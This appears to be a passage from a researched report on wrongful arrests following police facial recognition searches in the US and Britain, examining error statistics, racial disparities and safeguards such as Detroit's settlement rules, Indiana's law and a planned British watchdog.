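Britain has better figures on searches, because many forces use one national database. In November 2026, the inspectorate that oversees police in England and Wales published a review of searches made after a crime. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, reports 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match.

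The inspectors found that in some cases officers had relied too heavily on a possible match "without carrying out sufficient checks". This finding doesn't give a rate, and an officer can rely too heavily on a match without arresting anyone. But it shows that over-reliance on matches also occurs outside the United States, even in a country where a specially trained operator is supposed to examine the results before an investigator receives a name.

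The government had counted on those checks. It asked for the inspection after tests found racial bias in the search algorithm. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, it said that policing was "confident that established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from that bias. The inspectors' finding shows that this protection wasn't working in some cases, though it doesn't prove that the confidence was misplaced in general.

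A return rate of 74 per cent measures how often the software put at least one face on the screen, not how often a search succeeded. Scottish figures, which count results after people have examined the faces, are much lower. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 4,006 searches, which produced 57 positive matches or leads from the Police National Database and 24 from a database of child abuse images, a total of 81, or about 2 per cent.

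At the Scottish rate, the 291,341 searches would have produced about 5,900 leads. That rate may not hold, because forces search for different things with pictures of different quality. Police Scotland told Computer Weekly that it was working to improve the photographs it takes in custody. The review found that data on what happened after the matches was missing, so it can't show how many of the 81 leads identified the right person or ended in an arrest.

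Other British reviews suggest this gap will be hard to fill. The inspectors found that police did not always log their use of the software, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, made 107 recommendations to five forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The recommendations included keeping clear records of whose information the forces use and whom they share it with.

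### From eight known cases to fourteen

The only counts of innocent people arrested come from lists of cases that became public. In January 2025, the Post counted at least eight such arrests in the United States. Other news organisations had already reported six of them, and the Post revealed those of Christopher Gatlin and Jason Vernau. A 2026 list from the American Civil Liberties Union names fourteen people.

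The list grew partly because older arrests took time to surface, so the increase does not mean that wrongful arrests nearly doubled in a year. Robert Dillon, for example, was arrested in August 2024. Other additions are new, such as Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested three months after the Post's article.

Four of the people described earlier, Kimberlee Williams, Jason Killinger, Dillon and Alain Vizcay Osorio, had been arrested by the time the Post published its count but were not included in it. That brings the total at that point to at least twelve, up from the eight then known. Williams had been arrested more than three years earlier.

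The total also depends on which cases are counted. Police never ran a search for Killinger, because a casino's software had identified him. In Vernau's case, the software correctly named the man in the picture, but the picture showed the wrong customer. He would therefore count as someone arrested because police didn't look beyond a match, but not as someone a face search misidentified. Osorio's allegation that the detective had nothing but the match was still unproven as of December 2026.

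Before anyone can list a case, the person arrested has to learn that police used facial recognition. In Miami only about one in sixteen did, and all but seven states have no law explicitly requiring the authorities to disclose it. The person also needs evidence of innocence, which is hard to find for an ordinary day months earlier. Gatlin believes he was at home with his family on the morning of the attack, but police came to him eight months later, when he could no longer prove it. His public defender noticed a mention of facial recognition in the police report and spent time researching it. A defendant with a busier lawyer who faced a shorter sentence might have accepted a plea deal.

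All eight of the Post's cases ended in dismissal, so the list leaves out any innocent person who was arrested after a face match and then pleaded guilty or lost at trial. The records would show such a case as a solved crime. Francisco Arteaga, who pleaded guilty but maintains that he is innocent, may be one example.

The locations of the arrests also hint that the lists are incomplete. Detroit's police made three of the eight. The department may have been unusually careless, but local lawyers may also have learned what to look for from the publicity about Robert Williams's arrest in 2020. If so, other large cities may have similar cases that nobody has recognised.

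### Are the errors few?

Police and governments reply that the known errors are few compared with the crimes that face searches solve. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the technology with helping to catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year", a figure that is not limited to searches made after a crime. The 2023 edition of its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* cites a South Wales study in which identifying a suspect took minutes instead of about fourteen days. Speed can also protect innocent people, because police who find the right person quickly have no reason to keep investigating others.

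American police also credit facial recognition with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The investigation has led to more than 1,200 convictions, but federal investigators also gathered a great deal of other evidence, including phone location data and social media posts. The Capitol cases therefore support using a match as a lead, but provide little evidence of how reliable an arrest is when it is based on a match alone.

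Mistaken identification is much older than this software. The National Registry of Exonerations, an academic database, lists 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of the total. That number can't be compared directly with the fourteen cases, because an exoneration normally follows a conviction, while police and prosecutors dropped the Post's eight cases without one. A fair comparison would need to count everyone whom a mistaken witness had sent to jail for a few days or months before the charges were dropped, and the registry doesn't count those people.

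The more basic difficulty is choosing what to divide the number of wrongful arrests by. Most searches lead to no arrest, so dividing by searches makes the risk look smaller than it is for someone who is arrested. Miami's police made at least 186 arrests after 2,500 searches, or about 7 for every 100. Suppose, for illustration, that American police have run a million searches and made arrests at Miami's rate, that a quarter of those arrests lacked independent evidence, and that all the wrongful arrests were in that quarter. The table divides each total by the fourteen known cases, and then by 280, the number there would be if only one wrongful arrest in twenty became known.

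| Compared with | Fourteen known cases | If there were 280 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 searches | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 74,400 arrests | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 270 |
| 18,600 arrests without independent evidence | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 66 |

The million searches, the quarter and the one in twenty are all invented, so none of these rates is an estimate. But the same police work could produce an error rate of 1 in 71,000 or 1 in 66, depending on the denominator and on how many cases stay hidden. Anyone who quotes the lower rate to defend the technology, or the higher one to attack it, is relying mostly on their own assumptions about both.

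Laboratory results can't make up for the missing data either. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that there has been no independent real-world testing of the way police typically use the software, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing one face from a list. In the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, the estimated share of identified suspects who are innocent depends on how many of the suspects whom police put in lineups are guilty, and nobody has collected that figure. The students' choices with the largest gallery imply that 46 of every 100 suspects identified would be innocent if 30 per cent of suspects in lineups are guilty, but only 8 if 80 per cent are.

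A proper test would start with a random sample of searches from complete logs, so that cases nobody has complained about are as likely to be picked as famous ones. Independent reviewers would follow each search to its outcome and record what other evidence police had before any arrest. They would then use fingerprints, location records or other evidence to establish who committed the crime, without treating a conviction as proof, and count unresolved cases separately.

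A fairly small sample would be enough. If reviewers resolved 300 randomly chosen arrests and found no innocent people, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such arrests were of innocent people. They would also need to sample arrests that began with an anonymous tip or a witness, to find out whether face searches lead to wrongful arrests more often. In January 2025, according to the Post, few American departments kept any records of their searches.

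### Why were nearly all of them Black?

Facial recognition software misidentified seven of the eight people in the Post's count, and all seven are Black. It correctly identified the eighth, Vernau, who is White. The count covers cases known in January 2025, and the proportion may be different on the longer lists.

Seven cases are few, but chance alone does not explain very well why all seven people were Black. If half of the people police wrongly arrested in this way were Black, the chance that seven picked at random would all be Black would be less than 1 per cent. If 80 per cent were Black, the chance would be 21 per cent. The pattern suggests that Black people bear most of the risk, but it does not show why. The seven are also not a random sample. Three come from Detroit, where most residents are Black, and civil liberties lawyers who worry about racial bias may be more likely to hear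 of Black clients.

The software may be one cause. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they did White men, perhaps because the programs were trained mostly on pictures of White men. Newer programs make fewer errors, but the gaps remain. According to CaraComp, the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate for West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

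That ratio compares two extreme groups, and the risk can be small even when the ratio is large. If the rate for the men were one false match in 10 million comparisons, the rate for the women would be about one in 28,000. That might rarely matter with a good picture and a small gallery, but it would matter a great deal in a search of millions of faces.

The choice of product also matters. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that the error rates of the Cognitec algorithm, which police have used for national searches, differed significantly between White people and Black or Asian people. It found no such differences in the Idemia algorithm that Britain has chosen to replace it, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. Police commissioners complained that the authorities had known about the failures without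 telling the communities affected. Replacing the algorithm should help, but the laboratory tested Idemia's with sharp pictures, and the result may not hold for a picture of a hooded face on a platform.

Even software with equal error rates could produce unequal arrests, because a search can only return people who are in the gallery. American police arrest Black people at disproportionate rates, so they are overrepresented in mug shot galleries. A gallery with more faces from one group is also more likely to contain a close lookalike for a suspect from that group, which puts innocent Black people with old mug shots at greater risk of a false match. Gatlin was in the St. Louis gallery because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped for lack of evidence. British inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which left those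 people in the gallery.

The people who check the match may add to the disparity. Reviewers and witnesses are worse at comparing faces of another race, so a White examiner is less likely to notice that the software has confused two Black men. Police may also run more searches in cases with Black suspects, or be quicker to believe the matches. The known cases don't show how much each cause contributes, because every wrongful arrest required both that the software list the wrong person and that somebody accept the match. Testing the algorithm would measure only the software's contribution to the disparity.

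## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

A wrong match leads to an arrest only if a reviewer, a detective and often a witness or a judge accept it, so a safeguard could stop the error at several points. There is good evidence of the problems that most safeguards are meant to fix, but nobody has tested whether those safeguards would reduce wrongful arrests.

### Controlling what the reviewer sees

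Stewart and Kukucka found that random scores and invented histories influenced how people judged faces. They proposed several changes but did not test them. The proposals follow a method called *linear sequential unmasking*, which controls what a forensic examiner learns and when. The examiner avoids information irrelevant to the decision. If information is relevant but could cause bias, the examiner sees as little of it as possible, as late as possible, and documents its use.

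Withholding criminal histories from the reviewer has the strongest support. In the experiment, people accused the man with a criminal record far more often than the others, although the histories were assigned at random. A past conviction can't show whether two pictures are of the same person, so the reviewer loses nothing useful. The detective may still need the file, since it could show that the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime. The reviewer and the detective therefore have to be different people, and the safeguard fails if the reviewer looks up the candidate's record.

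The case for hiding scores is weaker. Random scores changed how similar the faces looked to people, but not whom they accused. In the London experiment by Mueller and colleagues, real scores from an accurate program improved people's judgments and showed them which of its answers were close calls. A police reviewer with a blurred picture and no threshold has less to gain from a score, but may still benefit.

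Shuffling the list could do harm. When Dror and Wertheim scrambled the order of fingerprint lists, examiners made more false matches in the lists of ten, and in one experiment they also missed more true matches. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time, as some police forces do in lineups, so that reviewers don't just pick the most similar face. But in the Italian experiment on lists of 50, people wrongly chose someone more often when they saw the faces one at a time than in a grid. That task relied partly on memory, so the result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to test the idea before adopting it.

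A compromise is to hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then let the reviewer change it if they document the change. Stewart and Kukucka accept that this would not necessarily prevent bias, but it would make the machine's influence visible. In the time pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who had only guessed at first switched to the system's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A supervisor who saw many such changes would know that the second answers added little. The record is of little use if reviewers see the score before filling it in, so the software could keep the score locked until they save an answer. Even then, reviewers would know that the software had chosen every face on the list.

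### Checking the reviewer

Stewart and Kukucka also want a qualified colleague to repeat the comparison without knowing the first reviewer's decision. At the error rates in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a second reviewer would approve 25 out of 100 wrong matches if they knew the first decision and 19 if they didn't. Withholding the decision would also lose about two true matches in every hundred. In practice both figures for wrong matches would probably be higher, because a face that has fooled one person is likely to fool another.

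So keeping the second reviewer unaware of the first reviewer's choice should help, but only modestly. The second reviewer would need to see the whole candidate list, because a colleague who receives just two photographs can guess that someone has already matched them. Ordinary approval is no substitute, since two colleagues approved the choice of Porcha Woodruff.

Another proposal is to add known-innocent faces to the candidate list, such as people who resemble the offender but died before the crime. A reviewer who picked one would certainly be wrong, like a witness who picks a filler in a lineup. Suppose each list has five candidates from the search and five known-innocent faces that look equally similar to the probe. If reviewers make 100 picks and 20 are known-innocent faces, about 20 of the other 80 are probably wrong too, because a mistaken reviewer has no reason to prefer one kind of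 face to the other. The department would learn that roughly a quarter of the names it sends to detectives are wrong, an error rate that almost no department knows today.

Adding filler faces to the list of possible matches measures errors better than it prevents them, because the department would not learn which names were wrong. It also makes lists longer, and reviewers do worse with long lists. A department could make its error rate look low by choosing fillers that nobody would mistake for the offender.

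### What training can and can't do

In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on law enforcement agencies to introduce facial recognition training. Its audit, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, found that few users at the FBI were trained. The audit shows how often agencies left out this safeguard, but not how many errors training would have prevented.

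Courses in comparing faces may not prevent many wrongful arrests. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits found in research as "small and inconsistent", although one study they cite found that teaching people to use the most informative facial features made them more accurate. Forensic examiners are much better than novices, but they also spend far longer on each comparison, so their results are weak evidence of what a short course would do for a detective.

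Training in the rules is different, because officers can't follow a rule they have never heard of. Richard Jager, who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno, admitted that he had received no training on facial recognition and arrests. A short session could teach officers like him that a match is not probable cause, but it probably wouldn't help them tell similar faces apart. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, the computer's labels influenced even the students who had been told to ignore them.

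### Detroit's ban on a match plus a lineup

The most detailed rules come from the June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes their text and lets a federal judge enforce them for four years, during which the police can't propose weakening them.

Under these rules, a facial recognition lead and a lineup identification are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request, which "must be supported by additional independent reliable evidence". Before police can hold a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime. This requirement would have ruled out the lineup in Woodruff's case unless the detective had found other evidence against her.

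Other rules address failures in Detroit and elsewhere.

| Detroit's rule | A case in which it could have helped |
|---|---|
| Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a lineup | A contractor who had seen only the video picked Robert Williams |
| Lineup photographs must date from around the time of the crime | Police used an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff |
| Nobody who knows which person is the suspect may be present at a photo lineup | A detective steered Michael Feldman towards Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis |
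| Only a close associate or relative may identify someone from video | A probation officer who had met Alonzo Sawyer twice identified him |
| The report on the match must list other photographs of the same person in the database | Williams's current licence photo was in the gallery, but neither algorithm returned it |

Some of the protections are weaker than they look. The rules bar officers from using the photograph that the search returned in a lineup, but another photograph of the same lookalike would still resemble the offender. The rules also tell officers to avoid lookalikes as fillers, so the suspect may be the only close lookalike in the lineup. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a lineup based on a match alone "a rigged lineup". Requiring other evidence before a lineup addresses that problem better than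 changing the photograph does.

The requirement also has a possible loophole. Detroit's list of acceptable evidence includes "eyewitness testimony", and the approval form has a box for "Witness Statements". A detective could tick that box for the same witness who picked the suspect from the lineup. That would break the rule against relying on a match and a lineup, but a busy commander might not notice. Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing, but Woodruff was arrested on a warrant that had several approvals. A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on each match, but both are allowed to know whom the first examiner chose.

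Some evidence since the change is encouraging. Biometric Update reported that Detroit's police made only nine searches in 2025, and only one produced a lead. Yu and Wessler's list of wrongful arrests includes no one arrested in Detroit after Woodruff in February 2023. But with a single lead in a year, the police had very little opportunity to arrest the wrong person, so we can't tell from this record whether they now corroborate matches properly. The main benefit so far may be that they search less. The settlement may not fully explain the improvement, because according to Fortune (2024) the police chief had already announced new policies in August 2023, requiring other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

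The settlement also required police to audit arrests and warrants that followed face matches between February 2017 and August 2023. They had 180 days to identify the independent evidence in each case, and had to notify prosecutors if there was none. Other departments could do the same if they have kept logs of their searches. These audits could also help people who pleaded guilty without knowing how police had found them.

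### Indiana's narrower law

Yu and Wessler describe Indiana's law as similar to Detroit's rule, but the law covers less. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who have identified a suspect through a face search need "other evidence, in addition to" the match before they hold a lineup. This requirement doesn't apply to arrests or warrants, so a detective who compared the two photographs himself and went straight to a judge, as the detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case did, would not violate it.

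The required evidence may also be weak. The Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) originally required a "basis, independent of" facial recognition, but in February 2025 a committee replaced those words with "other evidence, in addition to". Phone records would satisfy either version. An officer's opinion that the faces match is hardly independent of the search, but a prosecutor could argue that it is additional evidence.

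If police break the law, the identification is not automatically excluded from trial. In the committee's version, a breach "is admissible to support a claim of eyewitness misidentification", so a defence lawyer can raise it, but the jury may still hear what the witness said. A summary of the final law by BillTrack50, a legislation tracking service, describes the same consequence. There is also an exception when the normal procedures are "impossible or impracticable", though the committee's version still required an investigator who did not know who the suspect was. It is for the courts to decide whether police could use that exception to avoid finding other evidence.

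Officers may not know about the restriction on face matches. The State of Indiana's *2025 Legal Update* (2025), a summary of new laws for police, lists the instructions for witnesses, the number of fillers and the need to document confidence, but omits this restriction. Officers may have learned about it elsewhere, so the omission doesn't prove that they are breaking the law. But an officer who relied on the summary could follow all of its lineup rules and still hold a lineup that the law forbids.

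A legislative committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. Two other bills would have the state's attorney general study how police use facial recognition and artificial intelligence and recommend statewide policies (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*). The studies could supply missing data about police searches but would not by themselves restrict arrests.

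### Telling the judge and the defence

Disclosure supports the other safeguards because detectives can evade a rule about evidence by leaving the facial recognition search out of their paperwork. In Detroit, the report on a match must accompany any warrant request for the person it names. The report includes warnings that the match is not a positive identification and that any result is wrong if the offender has no photograph in the database. It must also include the original probe image, any changes to it and anything that might make the result unreliable. A judge who received such a report about Quran Reid would have known that the "credible source" was software.

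If prosecutors file charges, Detroit's police must give them the same report. The defence may then receive it as evidence that could help the accused, but the settlement does not require police to send it to the defence directly. Even after winning a court ruling, Francisco Arteaga never got the information he sought. A duty to disclose does little to help the defence if another agency has the records or nobody kept them.

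Disclosure also can't fix a search that the police know almost nothing about. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a stranger on a mailing list had run the search, so Montgomery County's police could not have described the candidate list. But they could have told the judge that they knew nothing about how the match was made, and that alone might have led the judge to ask for more evidence.

### Britain's planned watchdog

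On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the watchdog will also be able to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also plans a legal code of practice, independent tests for bias and a more accurate algorithm for searches after a crime, which forces can adopt from 2027.

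An inspector with access to search logs could find mistakes that no defendant has discovered. No American safeguard described here does this regularly. But it is unclear from the announcement how much other evidence police will need before an arrest. One of its most specific promises is about live cameras, which police are to use for facial recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present. The new algorithm should produce fewer wrong matches, but it would not have helped someone like Jason Vernau, whom the software correctly identified from the wrong video.

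William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he complains that the response "lacks detail in a number of key areas", including how oversight will work in practice and whether the new body will have enough resources. Parliament would have to settle the legal questions in a future Police Reform Bill. Until then, there is no evidence on whether forces will comply.

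### Better procedures or a ban?

Police leaders generally argue that the technology is safe if officers follow proper procedures. Miami's assistant police chief told Congress that his department treats matches "like an anonymous tip". In the Home Office's announcement, the former counter-terrorism chief Neil Basu supported live facial recognition provided an officer makes the final decision and there are legal safeguards and independent oversight. The trade body techUK said its members support clear and consistent regulation.

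The known cases give some support to the view that proper procedure may be enough when officers follow it. Detectives would probably have cleared most of the people who were wrongly arrested if they had followed the usual rule and looked for independent evidence. But many of the departments that The Washington Post found making arrests without such evidence already had that rule. Miami police arrested Vernau without checking the time of the fraudulent transaction. A written policy is therefore not evidence that officers follow it.

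The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites these failures as a reason to ban all police use of facial recognition. Its account goes further than the evidence in two places. It writes that officers "routinely" ignore protocol and arrest the computer's most likely match, but the Post counted departments that had done so at least once, not how often they did it. EFF also says the software misidentified Vernau, when it had identified the right man.

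EFF's main argument for a ban is that police would be tempted to identify people at protests even if the technology were perfectly accurate. That is a serious objection to surveillance, but evidence about wrongful arrests can neither confirm nor refute it.

The ACLU considers any police use of facial recognition "deeply problematic", but calls Detroit's rules the best in the country for departments that insist on using it. Robert Williams told Michigan Public in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that he was mostly happy with the settlement and expected it to make a real difference, although he had most wanted Detroit to stop using the technology.

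More than 20 American jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition, according to Yu and Wessler. A ban that police obeyed would prevent arrests like that of Angela Lipps, whom nobody in Fargo would otherwise have suspected. But police in San Francisco and Austin got around their bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches. A ban on police searches also may not cover matches from a bank or a casino. Police would lose correct leads too, and detectives would rely more on witnesses, who also make mistakes. Nobody has measured whether cities with bans have fewer wrongful arrests overall.

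A bill in Congress would stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026) unless Congress explicitly authorised it (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). But state and local police, not federal agencies, ran the investigations behind the known wrongful arrests.

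Ben Green rejects both a general ban on government algorithms and the usual assurance that a person will make the final decision. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for human oversight. One is a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition if important decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Green argues that people can't reliably provide such oversight, and that requiring it makes flawed tools seem acceptable. He says it gives agencies "a false sense of security" and shifts blame for errors from those who bought or sold the tools to the officials who use them.

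On the first point, the face-matching experiments support a milder conclusion. Untrained volunteers rejected about four in five of the closest lookalikes they saw, so human review stops many errors, but it still lets through enough to be dangerous when a search covers millions of faces. On the second point, events in Britain fit Green's argument well. The government responded to bias in its search algorithm by expressing confidence in police training and procedures, and inspectors then found that some officers had relied on matches without sufficient checks.

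Green's criticism applies less to a rule like Detroit's because he is writing about people who judge an algorithm's output, as a reviewer does when comparing two faces. Phone records or fingerprints can show that a match is wrong even if everyone who looked at the photographs was fooled. But the rule still depends on people to look for that evidence and on commanders to refuse requests that lack it.

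Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, rather than rely on a person to catch each error. The justification would have to include evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review it, and the agency could proceed only with approval. Few American police departments could meet that standard for face searches now, because most don't keep enough records to show what happened after their matches. The proposal would therefore stop many departments from running searches, but unlike a ban, it would let them resume if they could show that their checks worked.
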